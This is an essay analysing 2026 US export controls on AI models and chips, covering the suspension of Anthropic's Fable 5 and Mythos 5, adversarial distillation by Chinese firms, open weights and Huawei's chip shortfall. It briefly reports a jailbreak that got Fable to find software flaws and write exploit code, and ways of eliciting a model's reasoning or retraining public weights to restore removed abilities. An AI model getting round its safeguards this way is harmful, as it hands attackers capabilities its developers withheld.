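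### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable, the public version, had more safeguards than Mythos, including smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

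Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, June 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.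 Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received the evidence of a jailbreak only verbally.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody that night, even though the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans.

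On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order to let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that he also exempted those organisations' foreign staff and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Both models returned the next day.

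Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard that the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government early access to powerful new models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The Commerce Department thus used a temporary export control to get commitments about how an American company tests and releases its products at home.

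OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had made such a request before a release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed as a short-term step and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

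OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July after further government testing. Axios's July *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and noted that the 2 June order bars mandatory licensing of AI releases. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic and knew what had happened to a company that refused such a request.

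### Whether using a model is an export

The order applied to Anthropic's own staff because of the deemed export rule. Under that rule, giving a Canadian engineer in San Francisco access to the weights counts as an export to Canada. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control law, but notes that controlling them might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

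American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the regulations, wherever they were born. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) claims that a ban on foreign nationals locks most American laboratories' engineers out of their own models, citing a foreign-born share of up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories. But many of those engineers may have become citizens or permanent residents, so the share a ban would affect is smaller, and the figure does not show how much smaller.

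The government had a much weaker case for treating ordinary customers' use of a model as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department might reply that a customer could reconstruct much of the model from enough answers. But engineers can also reconstruct source code, with effort, from a compiled program, and BIS does not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

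Rozenshtein also considers treating a model's dangerous answers as the controlled item. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain listed items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so instructions for building such a tool might qualify. That theory would support a control on particular answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

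The legal grounds in the letter did not fit its scope well either. One was a provision on military intelligence users in particular countries, which BIS applied worldwide, so even civilians in Denmark needed a licence. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented. The other was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS often uses such letters to block chip sales to China, as Just Security notes, but had not used one to control access to a model. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

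An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the order. BIS's November rule on rented computing power applies to chips, so it does not depend on the theory behind the letter.

### A precaution or a warning to customers

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case for the order. If officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, a more complete jailbreak of Fable could have given the public capabilities that Anthropic thought only selected defenders should have. Three days after the release, officials had reason to wonder whether more jailbreaks would follow. David Sacks, a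 former White House AI adviser, said the first jailbreak had made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic's tests do not support that description. The company reports that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including one of its own small, older models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that Anthropic's safeguards, old and new, were extremely strong. If the tests are right, the order did not keep the demonstrated ability from Chinese military intelligence, which could have used a Chinese model. In that case, only officials' fear of what people might find next could justify the order.

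Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users, because a jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for a spy in Shanghai. The shutdown cut off both only because Anthropic could not tell them apart.

Some critics suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that punishing Anthropic was not their only aim, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who blamed the company. Girnus wrote that if it describes its product as a munition often enough, "eventually a government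 takes you at your word". In securitisation terms, Anthropic had helped to make the security claim and then objected to the exceptional measure that followed.

Kahn also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not see why a government that favoured selling advanced chips to China would bar Britain from using American models. The two policies are hard to reconcile because American officials had justified chip sales by arguing that foreigners should depend on American technology, and the June order gave foreigners a reason to avoid it.

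Graylin and Rosenwasser's main objection is that when Washington shows that access can vanish overnight, every foreign government and business learns that depending on American AI is risky. They point to three foreign models marketed in the following days. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, with weights that any company could download and run on its own machines. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

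These companies clearly saw a selling point, but training a leading model takes time, so the order can explain their advertising better than it can explain their models. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and low prices could explain much of it. Foreign customers cancelling contracts with American developers and citing the order would be better evidence of lost trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no such examples, but they were writing on the day Fable returned, when few customers had had time to switch.

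### Distillation

Distillation can move some of a model's abilities abroad without any export of chips or model weights. Suppose a developer wants its model to repair faulty software. It sends 100,000 faulty programs to a stronger model, collects the repairs, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes further uses. The developer can trick the stronger model into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. It can also use the stronger model to remove errors from training data or to grade its own model's attempts at hard tasks. Much of this computation runs on American chips, so a Chinese developer can save its own chips for training.

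Distillation is common and often legitimate. OpenAI has sold tools for it, and developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. CNAS calls distillation "adversarial" when it is large-scale extraction for a foreign adversary through unauthorised access, for instance with false identities.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That much text would cost $4.5 million to $12 million at the $30 per million tokens that OpenAI charged in June for its best model's output. This is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading training run costs, according to CNAS.

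CNAS compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, by one estimate. It says the extracted text is larger "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among three companies. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, roughly 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, so "about ten times" would be more accurate. These figures cover only the activity that Anthropic detected.

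Nobody has measured how much distillation improved the Chinese models. An analyst would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. Epoch AI has found that distillation helped some publicly available models on particular tests. CNAS adds that Chinese firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to make this effort if it didn't help them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This shows that the company valued the answers, but not whether they saved it two weeks or a year. Test scores do not settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in fields such as programming, but that could be because distillation works best in those fields or because the developers put more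 effort into them.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said the US government sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several reasons.

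The Chinese defence is right about the method but does not address the complaint about access. American developers accept distillation by customers who have permission, but object to competitors who use false accounts to get round a ban on service in China and terms that forbid using the model's answers to build a rival. The dispute therefore looks partly like one over fraud and breach of contract, which have legal remedies that don't depend on national security. But those remedies work poorly against a company in Beijing, which is one reason American officials turn to export controls and sanctions.

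### Finding and stopping distillation

A Chinese developer can hide behind resellers that buy access to American models through thousands of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that the provider closed. Resellers mix the developer's requests with those of ordinary customers seeking help with translation or code. One large reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its operating expenses.

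The company hosting a model sees every question sent to it, because the model could not answer them otherwise, but it may see only a small part of a campaign. If the developer spreads its requests across Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, none of them sees the full pattern. Amazon also promises cloud customers that it will not share their requests with the company that made the model.

CNAS proposes that American companies exchange coded signatures of suspicious requests, so each can recognise a campaign without reading the others' customer data. The government would first have to clarify that this does not breach antitrust or privacy law. This is the least drastic remedy and probably the most useful, because it directly addresses the fragmentation that lets campaigns go unnoticed.

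CNAS also wants BIS to put the resellers on the Entity List. But ten days before the June letter to Anthropic, CNAS wrote that BIS did not count a model's answers as items subject to the export regulations, so listing a reseller might not stop an American company from serving it. Under the theory behind the letter, BIS would already have the power to prevent this, so the legal question about Fable matters well beyond Anthropic.

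To avoid the problem, CNAS suggests that the president use emergency powers to bar Americans from providing AI services to named companies, and later cut those companies off from the American financial system if they continue. The exemption for "informational materials" could obstruct this, since a model's answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review. Congress could instead pass the Remote Access Security Act. Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the State Department to identify the companies responsible and authorise sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026.

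Sanctions would hurt a large company that needs foreign banks and customers, but a reseller can close and reopen under another name. Stricter identity checks would catch more resellers, but honest users would also have to prove who they are before asking a model for help.

### When capable weights are public

Distillation becomes much harder to stop once one developer has trained a model on an American model's answers and published the weights. Others can then train on the published model's outputs without contacting an American server.

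The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as equipment that officials can trace by serial number. Published software has no such chokepoint. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption programs as munitions, so supporters of one program, PGP, printed its code in a book, which they could lawfully send abroad for others to scan. Model weights are too long to print, but printing is unnecessary once they are on public websites. Even China's draft ban on exporting models trained on core data exempts those already released.

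Safeguards are also hard to preserve once people can download a model. Anthropic could add a new filter to Fable within two weeks because every request passed through servers running its software. Someone who downloads a model can run it without any filter. They can also train it further to restore abilities the developer left out, as researchers did with Evo 2's abilities involving viruses.

Chip controls still limit how much anyone can do with public weights. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would just fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. A small group of hackers could obtain such a server, legally or otherwise. A security service using the same model to read the messages of a hundred million people would need many thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore slow mass surveillance or the training of the next model, but they offer little protection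 against an attack that needs only one copy of the model.

American law could still affect where a public model runs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Chinese open-weight models on their clouds, and Congress could forbid that or keep the models out of government systems. Such rules might protect American users from a flawed or manipulated model, but they would not stop anyone abroad from using it. Congress could also require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights. That would raise the same free-speech problem as licences for genetic sequences, and developers in other countries could keep publishing.

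When one closed model has a dangerous ability that public models lack, the government can still try to gain time. An official told Axios in June that Fable had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos to defenders first so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The delay helps only if defenders finish the repairs, and a hospital or power company may need months to test and install a fix.

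## Judging whether the controls work

Whether export controls work depends on their aim. A delay of a few weeks may be enough for a government that wants hospitals to repair their software first, but not for one that wants to keep a weapon from an enemy permanently. American officials have cited both kinds of aim, delay and permanent denial, in defending the chip controls. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), more than three years after the October 2022 rules, the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, was still asking how to measure their success.

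The controls have at least four aims, which need separate measures because the controls can do well on one and badly on another. Controls meant to deny China a weapon succeed if military laboratories cannot get the chips they need. Controls meant to delay Chinese AI succeed if Chinese models arrive months later than they otherwise would. An analyst can judge whether the United States has kept a lead in computing power by comparing each country's total. Judging whether China's chip industry has slowed requires knowing how many chips Chinese factories make and how good they are.

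### Military users

The little public evidence about weapons suggests that the controls cannot keep a determined military short of chips. About 1,500 H200s meet BIS's definition of a supercomputer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. By the US government's measure of processing performance, a weapons laboratory would need less than 0.25% of that for its supercomputer, and Beijing can supply its armed forces first. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee in favour of stricter controls, cites a Reuters report that the server maker Super Micro's customers included two Chinese universities with close military ties, both of which were already on the Entity List.

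Controls can still make large military projects more expensive, since an army that wants to run AI across its whole intelligence service needs far more than 1,500 chips. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they have done so. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers and cloud companies report who their customers are. American intelligence agencies may know more than they publish.

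### The lead in computing power

The United States has a large lead in AI computing power on every available count. Epoch's October 2026 analysis of customs records and domestic production finds that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. An older Epoch count of known AI clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the world total and China 15 percent. The newer count tracks chips across borders while the older one adds up identified data centres, so the lower figure for China does not show that its share fell.

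Both counts have gaps. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and Chinese data centres are hard to observe. Counting chips by location also misses those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or the United States. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese developers by giving their models a platform on which to spread.

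It is harder to tell how much of the lead comes from the controls. Five American companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch's estimate, and they would have outspent Chinese companies under any export policy. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates what unrestricted sales might do. If Nvidia sold China as many H200s as the January 2026 rule allows, China's total processing power would rise by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level. A sevenfold American lead would then shrink to about twofold, if the American total stayed the same. Beijing's import limits kept deliveries far below the number the rule allows.

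### Chinese chip production

The evidence that the controls work is strongest for chip manufacturing, because analysts can trace Chinese shortages to particular things that China cannot buy. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, with Nvidia. Epoch estimated how much high-bandwidth memory each company can get, calculated how many finished chips that memory is enough for, and multiplied by each chip's speed. For 2026, it estimated 1.5 million Huawei chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and 5.9 million Nvidia chips with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's by this estimate, and no more than 6 percent anywhere in Epoch's uncertainty range.

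Other estimates are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high production by Huawei and still put Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which expects Huawei to produce 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026.

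Two controlled technologies, extreme ultraviolet lithography and high-bandwidth memory, explain much of the shortfall. Without the lithography, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million. Huawei's best chip of 2026 does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, just before BIS's restrictions took effect, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

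Epoch splits that gap into memory supply and computing per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can offer Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times, which leaves a total gap of about 100 times. More memory alone will therefore not let Huawei catch up. Epoch calculates that even if Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 percent as much computing power that year as Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

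These figures measure theoretical arithmetic speed. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for running trained models, Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2 percent instead of about 1 percent. Huawei also connects thousands of its weaker chips into one system to compensate, though its software is less mature than Nvidia's and probably wastes more of the chips' speed. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, add to China's total.

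Huawei also plans to get around the controls by stacking layers of circuits, so that old manufacturing methods can fit more transistors into the same area. American rules do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Huawei does not expect to use the method in an AI chip until 2030, and making it work on large chips will be difficult. For now, the controls have slowed Huawei and pushed its engineers towards tools that BIS does not restrict.

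A War on the Rocks article proposes judging the controls by how far they have impeded China's progress, which is fairer than expecting China's industry to go backwards. A Huawei phone with a chip of the 7-nanometre generation surprised Washington in 2023, but it was poor evidence that the controls had failed because, as the article notes, SMIC could already make such chips by 2022. By the article's test the controls have done well, although much of this is due to the Dutch refusal to ship lithography machines, which began in 2019, before the controls on AI chips.

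### The lag in AI models

Chinese AI models are much closer to American models than Chinese chips are to American chips. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 until about the start of 2026, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) also put the usual lag at about half a year.

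On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only those two models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

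"A couple of weeks" understates K3's lag behind Fable 5, which was at least five weeks, because K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 and still trailed it. American companies also hold back some of their best models. Lohn was already discussing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April, three months before K3. Still, other assessments support the view that the gap has become small. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an August study for the research firm Rhodium Group, rated China and the advanced democracies as level in AI models, but the democracies as dominant in chips and cloud services. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to State of AI, found that the performance gap had effectively closed.

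A country with perhaps a tenth of the world's new computing power can build a model this good because one training run uses only a small part of its total. A shortage has more effect on how many experiments a company can run before training and how many customers it can serve afterwards. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Distillation also lets a Chinese developer benefit from computing that an American company has already paid for.

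For that reason, the lag in months may be the wrong measure of who is winning. Lohn argues that American companies are racing to build the most capable system, while Chinese companies are trying to reach the most users with free models that are good enough. A six-month lag would do little to stop a company from reaching those users.

### Chinese accounts of the shortage

Feith lists leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint, and eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. DeepSeek's behaviour is more convincing evidence of a chip shortage than these statements. According to Epoch, it tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to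 Nvidia.

Chinese AI companies also legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials had begun mapping how they do this, and linked the review to K3. In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to these chips entirely. If this is accurate, renting American chips saved one of China's best developers about six months per release, and BIS's November rule could affect Chinese models more than four years of controls on shipments.

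Executives have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, because a shortage excuses a weak product and supports requests for state money. The shortage is also partly the Chinese government's choice. Lohn says the government has favoured domestic chips even when that meant shortages in the near term.

### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how two American policies would change the United States' lead over China in computing power. It compares the chips installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Under the transactional policy, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud companies, and the American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. Under strict enforcement, the United States blocks remote access and smuggling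 and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12.

By 2030, the result also depends on China's own factories. The last column below shows each ratio as China's computing power for every 100 units in the United States.

| American policy | China's chip production | American lead in 2030 | Chinese computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows weakly | 5 times | 20 |
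| Transactional | Grows strongly | 3 times | 33 |
| Strict | Grows weakly | 17 times | 6 |
| Strict | Grows strongly | 5 times | 20 |

Policy matters most in 2027, because Chinese companies still get so much of their computing power from foreign chips that enforcement can take away about half of it. By 2030, the effect of policy depends on how much domestic production has grown. If growth is weak, China has more than three times as much computing power under a transactional policy as under a strict one (20 against 6), but if growth is strong, it has less than twice as much. American enforcement is therefore most valuable when Chinese chip production grows weakly. Epoch's figures for Huawei make the weak case look more likely, although annual production and total installed computing power are different measures.

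The scenarios pair each policy with both strong and weak growth in Chinese industry, so they do not show whether the policy affects that growth. If strict enforcement pushed Chinese factories to grow strongly, when they would have grown weakly under a transactional policy, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 times either way, and the stricter policy would have gained only a few years of a larger lead before then. If Chinese factories would grow the same under both policies, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead whether that growth is strong or weak.

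Both scenarios assume that the United States prevents smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has not managed to do so far. Rhodium expects a muddled policy between the two, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing.

How much a temporary lead is worth depends on how quickly AI can be used to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, which the compute ratio doesn't measure. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think models may soon build their successors without human help, and that whoever gets there first could gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, two years of a twelvefold lead in compute would be enormously valuable. Anthropic has also argued for slowing American development for safety, which is easier if China cannot use the time to catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others expect more gradual progress,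 in which case the same two years would bring a commercial and military advantage that later events could reverse.

### Self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, American restrictions convinced Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency had become necessary, and companies that once preferred American chips now design products for Chinese ones. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also says that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* cites a May 2026 assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that China increased state-backed investment after each tightening of the controls.

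Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. It also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones, which the United States never restricted in a comparable way. On this view, selling chips to China helps Chinese developers and earns American companies only a few years of sales, because Beijing will replace them as soon as it can.

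This reply is convincing about the Chinese government but less so about Chinese companies. Before 2022, an internet company in Shenzhen had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and difficult software, whatever Beijing wanted, but the controls gave it one. Epoch AI describes how this could help Huawei improve its software, since developers with too few chips will work hard to get more from each one and report the faults they find. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, because official Nvidia sales had paused.

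Huawei has gained customers faster than it has gained the ability to make good chips. The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips while restricting their supply, and so far the restriction has mattered more. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers succeed. Dropping the controls on finished chips today might not win the customers back, because Beijing has already shown it will limit imports to protect Huawei.

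### Lost sales and allied complaints

American chipmakers spend part of their revenue on research, so they could eventually lose their technical lead if they lose a market. Foreign Policy In Focus makes this argument using economic modelling by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry. A contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that the controls reduce American companies' sales but says their position relative to competitors matters more. By this argument, losing a sale to Huawei does less harm than letting a foreign company make the sale instead and help China catch up.

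The argument about research money is weak for Nvidia at the moment. Memory is so scarce that Nvidia is considering putting less of it in its next flagship chip. It cannot make enough chips for its other customers, so it loses little by not selling to China. The argument would be stronger if demand for chips slumped. It is already stronger for American makers of chip factory equipment, because Japanese and Dutch companies sell China machines that American companies are not allowed to sell there.

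That difference also causes friction with allies. Feith wants Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions and supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would apply US law to their companies' products if necessary. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* says that the controls have spread from a few critical technologies to whole supply chains, so foreign companies bear more of the cost of an American policy. BIS's September 2025 rule on subsidiaries covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent was on the US Entity List. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, citing concerns about its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries warned that they would have to stop production for lack of cheap, ordinary chips.

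### Chinese retaliation

China's most effective countermeasure is to restrict minerals that are hard to get elsewhere. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after BIS extended its controls on memory and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began to require licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week. That October China announced much wider rules, which would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The United States has long regulated foreign products by their American content in much the same way.

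Some of China's export restrictions had causes other than the chip controls. The April restrictions responded to American tariffs, and China had held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in a territorial dispute as early as 2010. But retaliation has already weakened the chip controls. Feith, who supported BIS's rule on subsidiaries, says the administration shelved it because Beijing threatened retaliation. An April 2026 CSIS article, summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), argues that both governments now use their controls as bargaining chips and that this erodes the credibility of the American ones.

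Feith treats Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs that the policy is "biting". These show that the controls hurt China, but not that they hurt China more than the United States. The harm to the United States includes carmakers left without magnets.

### Delay and investment

Analysts who take a middle position accept that the controls slow China down but doubt that this is enough. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), a CSIS report from September, argues that the controls can delay Chinese progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly describes export controls as half of a strategy, with the other half being to build more computing power at home and with partners.

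This position fits the evidence on chips better than either extreme. Huawei is years behind but still improving, and a delay is more useful if the United States uses the time to build something. However, the position makes the policy harder to judge, because supporters can blame a disappointing result on too little investment. It would be more useful if it named the restrictions that cause the most delay with the fewest drawbacks. Epoch's analysis points to lithography equipment and memory, which few companies make and China has struggled to replace. Finished chips are easier to smuggle, and companies can also rent them.

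### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls. Researchers can judge some policies by comparing similar countries with and without them, but no other country resembles China in size, talent and ambition. Analysts therefore compare China's progress with what they expected, and their expectations have often been inaccurate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) collects early verdicts that the American restrictions had left Huawei "crippled" and "decimated", though the company is now the main supplier of Chinese AI chips.

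There are three possible explanations for why Chinese models have come so close to American ones. The first is that the controls may have failed because developers learned to do more with less computing power. *Whack-a-Chip*, a 2024 paper by Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie, reached this conclusion and described how Tencent ran a large model on H20s. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before the limits on the H20, the H200 sales and the rule on rented computing power. Its point about efficiency is still relevant, but American developers can use the same methods on more chips.

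The gap may also be small because Chinese developers got around the controls. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate, not counting what Chinese companies rent. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) take this view in *No Red Flags*, and add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If they are right, K3 is weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do under controls that worked.

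The controls may take years to have an effect. Chinese companies bought H800s legally until October 2023 and H20s after that, and they stockpiled foreign memory until the end of 2024. A model released in the summer of 2026 could still rely on all of this hardware. Chinese developers would not depend mainly on hardware made in Chinese factories until 2027, when American companies will be installing much faster chips.

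These explanations lead to different predictions. If developers have learned to do without the best chips, a leading Chinese company should soon train a model near the American frontier entirely on domestic hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If leakage explains the small gap, Chinese releases should slow soon after the November rule takes effect, as Moonshot reportedly expects. If the controls have a delayed effect, the gap should widen more gradually, even if smuggling and renting continue at the same rate.

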